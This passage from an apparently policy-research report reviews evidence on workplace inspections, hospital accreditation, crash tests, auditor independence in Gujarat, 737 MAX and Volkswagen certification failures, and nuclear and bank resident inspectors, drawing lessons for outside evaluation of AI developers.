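| 3.5% | Effect of being chosen in the published analysis, over five years |
| 9% | Effect of an inspection, allowing for visits to workplaces that were not chosen |

Most of the gap between 3% and 9% comes from workplaces that didn't get what the lottery assigned them. According to the online appendix by Johnson and colleagues, inspectors had visited 78% of the chosen workplaces by the end of the fourth year after the draw, but also 28% of the others. The lottery changed the chance of an inspection by only 50 percentage points. If that produced a 3.5% fall in injuries, an inspection itself should produce about twice that, or 7%. This rough correction ignores when the visits took place, and Johnson and colleagues' own adjustment gives 9%.

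The published estimate of the effect of being chosen has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points and is just statistically significant by the usual threshold, which Arnold Ventures' estimate of 3% narrowly missed. The two analyses used somewhat different samples and periods, and their estimates differ by half a percentage point, which is too little to call one a success and the other a failure.

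*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) compares the federal 9% with California's 9.4% and concludes that the benefits of inspection are widespread. The match is encouraging, but it is partly a coincidence because the two figures measure different things. California's covers all compensation claims at single-site firms with an average of 34 employees, while the federal figure covers only serious injuries, mostly at workplaces with at least 40 employees and injury rates several times the national average.

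The federal study also relies on employers' own reports of injuries. An inspection might lead an employer to keep fuller records, which would hide some of the benefit, or to report fewer injuries to avoid another visit, which would exaggerate it. When the researchers left out every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for bad records, the estimated effect of being chosen rose slightly, to 4%.

It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied the same federal program by comparing workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put them on the list. Inspections reduced injuries that led to time off, restricted work or a transfer, but only in the following calendar year. But in California, Levine found signs that the improvement lasted at least five years.

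Even a small effect can justify the cost of an inspection. Each one cost OSHA about $3,400, and Johnson and colleagues put the social cost of a serious injury at about $53,500, so preventing 2.4 injuries saves roughly $128,000. This comparison leaves out what employers spent on repairs. The researchers also estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they were likely to do the most good.

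These studies show that visits help, without showing exactly why. Inspectors looked for hazards, issued fines and talked to managers about how to run a safety program, so the benefit could have come from finding faults or from getting managers' attention. (Fear of a second fine may have helped too.)

Johnson and colleagues tested separately whether the threat of an inspection was enough to reduce injuries. Workplaces just above the cutoff were about 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. Among workplaces that inspectors never reached, those above the cutoff had no fewer injuries than those below it. But OSHA did not tell employers they were on the list until an inspector arrived unannounced. Employers could hardly respond to a threat they didn't know about, so the result is weak evidence on whether an announced threat would work.

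### Naming violators

OSHA's press releases give better evidence of deterrence. In May 2009 the agency told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. It did not make the cutoff public. An employer fined $39,000 was probably much like one fined $41,000, but the second was considerably more likely to appear in the local newspaper.

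Johnson (2020) used this difference in *Regulation by Shaming* to study workplaces near the publicized employers. A press release led to 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where he teaches. The effect weakened with distance but persisted at 50 kilometers. Serious accidents also fell. The press release did not lead OSHA to inspect these neighbors, so the improvement can't have come from its inspectors pointing out violations there.

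Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. A working-paper version (Johnson 2017) put the number at 40 or more. He called that earlier estimate conservative, but the jump to 210 suggests that the number depends heavily on assumptions. The underlying finding that press releases improve compliance doesn't depend on the exact number.

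The study has other limits. Regional offices followed the cutoff loosely, so crossing it raised the chance of a press release by only 25 to 30 percentage points. Johnson could see violations only at workplaces OSHA later inspected. He relied on inspections OSHA had planned in advance to keep accidents and complaints from distorting the comparison.

He found improvement only where labor unions were strong. Employers seem to have feared that workers would use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Pressure from customers may matter too. A week after OSHA publicized violations at a maker of flavorings, Starbucks stopped buying from it. A former head of OSHA said company lawyers had told him that their clients feared the press release more than the fine.

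A press release therefore works only if its audience can put pressure on the company. The American Economic Association points out in an article on the research that the decline of unions and local newspapers might weaken the effect. The regulator must also be free to publish, unlike evaluators working under a confidentiality agreement with an AI developer.

### Hospitals while the inspectors are in the building

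The Joint Commission, a private nonprofit whose surveyors visit without warning, accredits most American hospitals. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined whether patients admitted during the week of a visit did better than those admitted in the three weeks before or the three weeks after. The study covered 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012.

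Healthcare Dive reported that 7.03% of patients admitted during an inspection died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. That is about one fewer death per 550 patients. In major teaching hospitals, mortality fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. The hospitals admitted about as many patients as usual and kept them about as long, so they don't seem to have improved their figures by turning people away.

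The researchers did not find that the improvement came from anything surveyors concentrate on, such as hospital-acquired infections. In Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article, they suggest that doctors and nurses were more careful because someone was watching. In the Harvard Chan School's *Patients’ chance of dying decreases during hospital inspections*, Barnett compared the staff to drivers who slow down when they see a police car.

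This is the best evidence that an inspection can work through attention alone, though the researchers inferred the attention from the difference in deaths rather than observing it. That difference is small, and for teaching hospitals the adjusted estimate is only just distinguishable from zero. It also isn't evidence of a lasting repair, because if surveyors had got hospitals to fix something important, patients in the following weeks would have benefited too, which would have reduced the measured difference.

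Accreditation itself has a weaker record. In 2018 Lam and colleagues compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 reviewed by state agencies instead, using data on more than 4 million Medicare patients aged 65 and older. *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers* (Commins 2018) reported that accredited hospitals had no lower mortality, and that their readmission rate for 15 common medical conditions was only slightly lower. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

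Hospitals weren't assigned to these groups at random. Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, told the *Wall Street Journal* that big, wealthy hospitals were more likely to choose the Joint Commission (Advisory Board, 2018). That should have made accreditation look better than it is, which makes the lack of a difference more striking. The results suggest that private accreditors protect patients about as well as state inspectors do. They don't show how patients would fare with neither, because every hospital in the study had some kind of outside check.

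Much of the research on accreditation is favorable. Pellegrini (2019), in a column published by the American College of Surgeons, counted 170 articles with a statistical analysis, of which 135 favored accreditation or certification and only 4 went against it. He argues that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. But a count gives weak studies as much weight as strong ones, and hospitals that seek accreditation may be better run to begin with. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of patients' outcomes, of which 15 reported benefits and 5 did not. A later study, *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, found no significant overall improvement and a possible, unexplained rise in deaths.

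### Restaurant grades and crash tests

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) compared the county with the rest of California and found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by about 20%. Restaurants' inspection scores rose, and customers became more responsive to hygiene. For years the grading program was a favorite example of how a simple label could make people safer.

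Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reexamined the case in 2019 with more years of hospital data and a separate set of illness reports. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades appeared, so illness was bound to fall once the outbreak ended. They also applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, and found the same apparent benefit. The grades may still have changed where people ate, but there is no longer good evidence that they kept anyone out of the hospital.

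Crash tests are a stronger case, because the test resembles the harm it is meant to predict. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which auto insurers fund, generally buys cars from dealers and crashes them, so it doesn't need the maker's permission. By its own figures, drivers of cars rated "good" in its older frontal test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor." Drivers of cars rated "good" in its side-impact test are 70% less likely to die in a crash on the driver's side than drivers of cars rated "poor."

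These figures show that the ratings measure real differences in safety, but not how many lives the ratings saved. Cars would have become somewhat safer without them, because of regulation and better engineering. But the ratings do seem to have changed designs. In 2012 the institute introduced a harder test, in which only the driver-side quarter of the car's front hits a barrier. Many cars did badly, and makers strengthened them.

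In 2016 the institute ran the same crash test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned a good rating on the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger side. Some makers had reinforced the side the institute tested and neglected the other. Drivers were better protected than before, but buyers could not rely on the rating for the whole car.

### Bangladesh after Rana Plaza

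On April 24, 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. The day before, an engineer had seen cracks in the building and warned that it was unsafe. A bank and shops on the lower floors closed, but garment factory managers ordered their employees back to work. The engineer's warning came in time, but nobody with the power to keep the building empty acted on it.

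Clothing brands and labor unions then signed the legally binding Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which gave inspectors more leverage. Engineers examined factories for structural, electrical and fire hazards, and the Accord published their reports. The brands promised to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. By October 2014 the engineers had inspected 1,106 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards. This is strong evidence that skilled outsiders can find faults that managers, officials and buyers' earlier auditors had missed or tolerated.

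It is harder to say how many lives the Accord saved. Far fewer garment workers died in factory disasters in the following years, but most of the deaths just before the Accord began came from two events, Rana Plaza and a fire at the Tazreen factory five months earlier. Deaths would probably have fallen anyway. The government, a rival group of North American brands and the factories were also making changes at the time.

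Laura Boudreau ran an experiment with the North American group in 84 factories. The brands randomly chose which suppliers would first have to comply with a Bangladeshi law requiring safety committees of workers and managers. In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), she reports that enforcement increased compliance and slightly improved measures of safety, without hurting the factories' business. The gains came from factories that were already better managed. This fits the American finding that inspections do more good in some workplaces than in others, although Boudreau tested the enforcement of one rule, not building inspections.

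In July 2017 a boiler explosion killed more than ten people at Multifabs, a factory that the Accord had inspected. The inspections did not cover boilers at the time.

### Rare disasters and products that keep changing

The best of these studies provide good evidence that outside checks can improve safety. But the benefits are mostly modest, and researchers could detect them only because injuries and hospital deaths are common. As a rough calculation, suppose that accidents happen independently and that inspection prevents 9% of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual standard of significance, a study would need about 1,800 accidents in the uninspected group and nearly as many in the inspected one. Even if inspection prevented half of all accidents, the study would need about 50 accidents in the uninspected group and 25 in the inspected one.

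A trial of outside checks on AI developers could not count catastrophes, because there will never be enough of them to study and even one would be unacceptable. It would have to count something more frequent, such as safeguard failures or security breaches. But progress on small accidents can mislead people about the risk of large ones. A refinery can prevent falls and cut hands without making an explosion any less likely. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. A panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had treated its improving record on personal injuries as a sign that its dangerous processes were under control.

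Inspectors can check for the risk of a rare disaster even without statistics on how often it happens. The Accord's inspectors could identify dangerous factories because structural engineering is mature enough that they could calculate how much weight a column would bear. Evaluators of AI models can show that a particular safeguard fails, but they have no comparable way to calculate whether a model will cause a catastrophe. Nuclear plants and banks, whose worst failures are also rare, rely partly on inspectors who work on site, and the record of those inspectors is more relevant to AI than the record of yearly visits.

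A separate difficulty is that AI products change quickly. A guard on a saw keeps protecting workers for years, and a crash rating usually applies until the maker redesigns the car, but a repair to one version of an AI model may not carry over to the next. Changes to the developer's habits, such as testing every new version before its own employees use it, might last longer. None of the studies tested this directly. The disagreement over whether workplace improvements last one year or five suggests that habits can fade even in slow-moving industries.

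The four ways in which inspection works don't carry over to AI equally well:

- Finding faults carries over best. METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring that the company hadn't known about, much as the engineers did in Bangladesh. An evaluator with only black-box access is more like an inspector who has to stay outside the factory.
- Deterrence carries over only if a bad result has consequences. OSHA inspectors arrive unannounced, issue fines and can name the violator. Most AI evaluators come by invitation, have no power to fine anyone and may need the developer's consent to publish.
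- Attention should carry over to the people who build AI, who may well take more care while outsiders are in the office. The hospital study gives little reason to expect this to continue after the outsiders leave, which is an argument for frequent or lengthy visits.
- Informing buyers probably carries over worst, because the people an AI model harms may not be its buyers. Developers could also tune a model to a published test, as carmakers did with the driver's side.

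All of this assumes that inspectors report what they find. OSHA's inspectors are government employees whom employers neither choose nor pay, so the workplace studies can't show what happens when a company picks its own inspector. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested this.

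## What happens when the company chooses and pays its checker

When a company pays for its own audit, it also decides whether to hire the same auditor again. An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose that client and scare off others. The conflict of interest is obvious, but the damage is hard to measure because outsiders rarely know what an honest report would have contained. In Gujarat, four economists checked auditors' reports by having independent engineers repeat the measurements.

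### Two sets of rules for 473 factories

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired an audit firm, which measured the factory's smoke and wastewater on three visits and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify anyone who filed a false report.

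By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed the audit results were unreliable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the required samples.

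The researchers and the board took all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly chose about half for new rules. The other plants kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, so a plant could neither reward a good report nor bargain for a cheap one.
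- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

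A 20% chance of a repeat is a strong threat to an auditor who invents many results. If visits were chosen for repeats independently, an auditor who invented the results of ten visits would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings at these plants as within the legal limit. For particulates (soot and dust), they reported 7% of plants in violation when 59% were. They also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range, so plants cleaning up only as far as the law required can't explain the auditors' figure.

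The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. The improvement was incomplete, since auditors under the new rules still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

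About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than plants under the old rules, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). The estimate falls to 0.11 when the highest 1% of readings are capped, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, since the plants had long records of violations.

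Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The board's penalties probably explain this, since plants had little reason to fear an honest report unless the board was likely to act on it. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over.

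### Why the parts can't be separated

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the changes separately, and some of the changes would probably fail alone. For example, a flat fee would not stop a plant from looking for a lenient auditor if it could still choose its own.

Two comparisons suggest that paying auditors for accuracy and repeating their work may each have helped, though neither comparison was randomized. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as accuracy pay began. Audit firms whose work the engineers had recently repeated also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they began to expect checks there too. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have achieved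 much without monitoring, since an auditor could have kept the money or passed some of it back to the client.

Governments that copy the experiment may therefore leave out an essential part of it. 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the study, dates Gujarat's reform to January 23, 2015. The board adopted random assignment, a fixed fee and repeat checks, and software has chosen the auditors since March 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network, says factories pay the fee. Neither organization lists the accuracy bonus among the changes the board adopted.

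Later evidence on Gujarat's audits is less encouraging. *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's national auditor, the CAG, examined 26 of the state's environmental audits from 2017 to 2019. Only six calculated the plant's total air emissions, and five of those got them wrong. The board had not challenged the auditors over the missing data. Some readings didn't match the board's own inspections, and the public couldn't see the reports. The state government replied that its limits applied to concentrations, not total emissions. The sample was small and had no comparison group, so it is weak evidence about random assignment, but it suggests the board was making poor use of the reports.

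India has since extended random assignment to the whole country through the Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued that August. The rules leave the size and payment of fees to later guidelines. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues for a central or pooled fee, so that companies don't pay their auditors directly. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, by two law students in Law and Other Things, objects that the rules don't require publication of audit reports and criticizes a provision that lets a government official's findings override the auditor's.

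### Aircraft, implants, cars and mortgages

Gujarat's audit market was local and cheap, but similar conflicts of interest contributed to much larger failures elsewhere.

| | Who chose the checker | Who paid | What the checker didn't know | Who found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing chose the employees who certified much of the aircraft for the FAA | Boeing paid their salaries | FAA staff didn't know how far new flight software could act | Investigators, after the first of two crashes |
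| PIP breast implants | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The implants contained industrial silicone | French government inspectors |
| Volkswagen diesels | Governments in the US; largely the manufacturer in Europe | The manufacturer paid most of the costs | Software recognized the official test | University engineers who tested cars on the road |
| Mortgage securities | The bank selling them | The bank | Many of the underlying loans were bad | Investors, when borrowers defaulted |

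Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. It relied on one of the two sensors that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS in both fatal crashes. On the Lion Air flight in October 2018, MCAS forced the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it.

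During development, Boeing had changed MCAS so that it could move the tail's horizontal stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Because of the deception, the manuals for airline pilots didn't mention MCAS. One of the two technical pilots was the only person prosecuted, and a jury later acquitted him.

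The Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA still depended on the company for their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure listed the employees' conflicts of interest among its preliminary findings in March 2020.

Yet FAA employees, whom Boeing neither chose nor paid, also failed. The agency sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The House Transportation Committee blamed "regulatory capture," in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the 737 Max's certification had followed the rules. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, replied that the aircraft was "compliant and not safe," Good Morning America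 reported.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and not everyone shared its view of delegation. A panel of outside safety experts called the FAA's certification process effective and opposed dismantling it, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The panel could point to decades when manufacturers' employees did much of the certifying and flying became much safer. Congress kept delegation, but the 2020 law that limited self-certification also requires the FAA to approve the individuals who do this work and prohibits companies from interfering with them.

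Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. At least 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, which ruptured more often than other brands' implants.

European law let PIP choose its certifier from dozens of approved bodies, and it hired TÜV Rheinland of Germany. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and falsified records. TÜV did not examine the business records that could have revealed the silicone purchases, and it did not order tests of the implants. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

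TÜV maintained that PIP had deceived it, and courts disagreed about its liability. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, though they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. An honest auditor could therefore have followed the rules and still missed the fraud. Paying TÜV from a central pool would have removed a reason to be lenient, but TÜV would still have needed to visit unannounced or test an implant to discover the silicone. Europe's newer rules require at least one surprise audit every five years, though manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers.

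A better-paid or more independent official laboratory might not have caught Volkswagen, because its diesels were clean during the standard test. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on ordinary roads. It expected to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times the limit, although both had passed in a California laboratory. A BMW in the same study mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so diesels didn't inevitably have this problem.

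The university's engineers didn't need Volkswagen's permission to test the cars on the road because they could rent or borrow them. Their tests uncovered the problem, but they couldn't see the software and didn't know why the results differed. Regulators in California and at the Environmental Protection Agency needed more than a year of further questions and tests to get an explanation. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators used their power to refuse approval for its next diesel models.

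**Credit ratings.** Investors originally paid for credit ratings, but bond issuers have paid for most of them since the 1970s. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank selling mortgage securities could ask several agencies for their likely ratings and hire the most generous. The commission that investigated the crisis for Congress found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

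The agencies' errors were partly due to who paid them. They also relied on house-price data from unusually good years, and many banks with their own money at stake made the same mistake. But Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

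This case also weakens the argument that auditors will stay honest to protect their reputations. A few large rating agencies dominated the market, and each had a valuable reputation to lose. But a reputation for accuracy is valuable only if customers want accuracy, and banks with weak securities to sell wanted high ratings.

### Rules for independence, and what they cost

The reform with the strongest case is taking the choice of auditor away from the company. Gujarat's old system limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, but the plant then chose another firm. Requiring a new auditor therefore does little if that auditor also has to please the client. In 2010, the Senate voted for a similar reform to credit ratings, under which a board would assign rating agencies to new securities. The final law called for a study first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the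 board.

Whose money pays for the audit probably matters less, as long as the company can't change the amount or withhold it. Drug companies pay fees to the FDA, and Gujarat's factories now pay a fixed fee for auditors they don't choose. Paying auditors from a central pool separates them further from the companies they audit, but somebody has to fund the pool, and the experiment used money the researchers had raised. The fee also has to cover the work. In Gujarat, the flat fee was nearly twice what plants under the old rules paid.

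Auditors also need checking. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who repeat the measurements could eventually collude with the auditors, so a regulator might have to replace them too. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created an oversight board that investigates and fines the auditors of public companies. But those companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the board mostly punishes bad audits without removing the auditors' reason to be lenient.

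The PIP and Volkswagen cases also suggest that the manufacturer shouldn't know exactly when or how a check will happen, and that the auditor should examine some products obtained from ordinary customers. The Gujarat experiment didn't test this rule. Unpredictable checks are less fair to companies, which can prepare for a published test but may dispute the results of an unfamiliar one. The results are also harder to compare. Regulators can keep a standard test for comparison and add unpredictable ones to catch cheating, as Europe did when it added road tests for new car models in 2017.

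Finally, the auditor's findings have to reach someone who can act on them. In Gujarat, a board could cut off a plant's electricity, and in the Volkswagen case, regulators could withhold approval. A regulator that receives the findings needs public money for staff to read them and experts to understand them.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that Gujarat's new rules cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They caution that these figures rest on strong assumptions and include only part of what plants spent on reducing pollution. An audit of an airliner or an AI developer would cost far more, and its benefits would be harder to estimate because the disasters it might prevent are rare.

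### Would an appointed auditor know enough?

A company that chooses its own auditor can pick one that understands its product. Random assignment might send a car engine specialist to examine a jet. Even a well-qualified newcomer would have to learn how the company's systems fit together and which employees could answer her questions. Such knowledge hardly mattered in Gujarat, where measuring the smoke from one factory is much like measuring it from another, so the experiment can't show how well random assignment would work for complicated products.

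Some evidence from accounting supports the objection. In 2004 Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy compared American companies caught in accounting fraud with similar companies that weren't. Fraud was more likely in an auditor's first three years with a client, and they found no sign that it was more likely in long relationships. New auditors may miss fraud, but companies in trouble may also change auditors more often, so the comparison doesn't prove that inexperience was to blame. These companies had also chosen their new auditors, so the study can't show whether auditors appointed by someone else would have done worse.

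A company that can choose an auditor for expertise can also choose one for leniency, and outsiders can't easily tell which it did. If a regulator assigned the auditor instead, it could reduce the loss of expertise by drawing only from a list of auditors qualified for that kind of product. The company could object to a particular auditor for a stated reason, such as work for a direct competitor, but could not pick the replacement. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year in complex fields, so that auditors don't have to start again every time.

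Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, all certified to do much the same work. Frontier AI models have only a handful of experienced evaluators in each specialty, and some depend on developers for access or money. A lottery among three organizations would offer little protection if all three wanted future work from the same developer. At first, it might be more practical for a public body to appoint the evaluator and set the fee, and for a second evaluator to repeat some of the tests.

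Auditors on longer assignments could learn more about a company, but they would also have time to make friends there and get used to its way of doing things. Regulators face the same problem when they station inspectors at a nuclear plant or a large bank for years.

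## Resident inspectors, peer review and accident investigation

Regulators of nuclear plants and large banks keep inspectors on site for years at a time. Nuclear companies send their own experts to examine one another's plants, and air crash investigators work alongside the engineers who built the aircraft. These outsiders get much closer to a company's daily work than Gujarat's pollution auditors did, so they understand it better but find it harder to stay independent.

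### Inspectors who work at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, began stationing inspectors at plants in 1978, a year before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the NRC's background paper on these resident inspectors, every plant has at least two. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check that the plant has fixed known problems. Employees can bring safety concerns to them directly.

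Nuclear plant owners had no choice about accepting resident inspectors. Federal rules require a plant to give them free office space and the same access as regular employees. Staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless she asks them to. The inspector reports problems to the plant and to her own managers, and the NRC can fine the company or order it to shut down the reactor.

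To keep residents independent, the NRC discourages them from socializing with plant employees and makes them disclose any earlier relationships. An NRC manual issued in June 2026 requires residents at nuclear fuel factories to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site.

The NRC also limits how long a resident can stay, but it has repeatedly relaxed the limit. In 1997, NRC staff thought the five-year limit then in force had helped inspectors stay objective, though they were already preparing to try a seven-year limit. In September 2025 the commission raised the limit from seven years to ten because it had trouble filling the jobs. The old rule forced inspectors to move at least every seven years, as Commissioner Hanson (2025) pointed out in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*. The commissioners asked for a later study of how the change affects recruitment and retention,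 according to Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*, but not of how it affects objectivity.

In 2026 the NRC cut back its other inspections. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) proposed 38% fewer hours of direct inspection while keeping two residents at each plant. King, who runs the agency's staff, argued that plants had become safer. Events that could have led to reactor damage had fallen by about 60% in 25 years, and emergency shutdowns had roughly halved. But plants achieved this record under the heavier inspection program, so it can't show how safe they will be with less inspection.

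The commission approved the plan and went further in places, such as choosing an engineering inspection every three years when staff had suggested a yearly one. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the NRC is halving its security inspections and will eventually stop running mock attacks on plants and watch the companies run their own.

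### Closer supervision of banks

The largest American banks also have government examiners on site. Charnock and colleagues note that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, keeps a continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Bank supervisors usually begin by telling a bank in confidence what it must fix. If the bank doesn't, they can fine it or restrict its growth and dividends. Banks put up with this partly because they can't operate without a charter and deposit insurance.

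Working on site did not always make bank examiners tough or well informed. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia professor, to review its supervision. He reported in 2009 that its staff deferred too much to the banks. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades made in London. The *New York Times* reported that more than 100 federal examiners were working inside the bank at the time, but none in the office that made the trades.

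The effect of closer supervision is hard to measure because supervisors spend more time on large and risky banks. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, got around this by using the Federal Reserve System's districts. Each of the twelve regional Reserve Banks supervises the bank holding companies based in its district and pays most attention to the largest ones. The district borders are about a century old and no longer match where the big banks are. In 2014 the largest bank in the St. Louis district had $26 billion in assets, while the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A medium-sized bank could therefore be a top priority for supervisors in one district but not in another.

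Supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014 confirmed that the top banks in each district, roughly the largest five, got about twice as many hours of supervision as similar banks elsewhere. Hirtle and colleagues then matched each top bank with two banks from other districts that were similar in size, complexity, market share and type of business. They had 2,959 quarterly observations of top banks from 1991 to 2014.

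The top banks, which were closely supervised, had about 25% fewer bad loans as a share of lending, although this difference was significant only at the 10% level. Their earnings were about 40% less volatile, and the statistical evidence for this was stronger. The gap was widest in downturns, when a bank failure would do the most damage. The top banks were just as profitable as the others and grew no more slowly.

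Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge that the top banks might have differed in ways they couldn't measure, such as how much competition they faced. All three worked for the New York Fed, which supervises banks. The method can't be used for the very largest banks, because no similar bank elsewhere gets less attention. The largest bank they could match had just under $100 billion in assets, so the study provides little evidence about the resident teams at giant banks.

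Hirtle and colleagues could not observe how supervision had worked either. They suggest it may give a bank's own risk managers more influence over colleagues chasing short-term profit. They also cite studies suggesting that banks took more risks and earned less after a nearby supervisory office closed, which is some evidence that having supervisors close by helps.

### Nuclear companies that inspect one another

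After Three Mile Island, the companies that ran American reactors feared that a second accident anywhere could close all their plants. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant and push the weak ones to improve. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), named for this shared risk, describes the result as a surprising success for self-regulation.

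About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of its own employees and staff on loan from other nuclear companies. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work, interview staff, and compare the plant with the best in the industry rather than with the legal minimum. INPO then presents the findings to the company's chief executive in person and grades the plant. The visitors also take home ideas from the plant. INPO's chief executive told a national commission that about 13,000 people had served on these teams by 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

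INPO keeps its reports and grades from the public. It argues that confidentiality makes companies more willing to share their mistakes, and that employees speak more freely if their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. A public interest group asked the NRC for INPO reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency withhold the reports, which INPO had provided voluntarily. The disadvantage is that people who live near a plant can't find out how its peers rate it.

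INPO's grades reach people who can put pressure on a plant. At an annual meeting, chief executives learn how one another's plants scored, and none of them wants to be at the bottom. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grade when it sets a plant's premiums. In its first 15 years, INPO also persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular problems.

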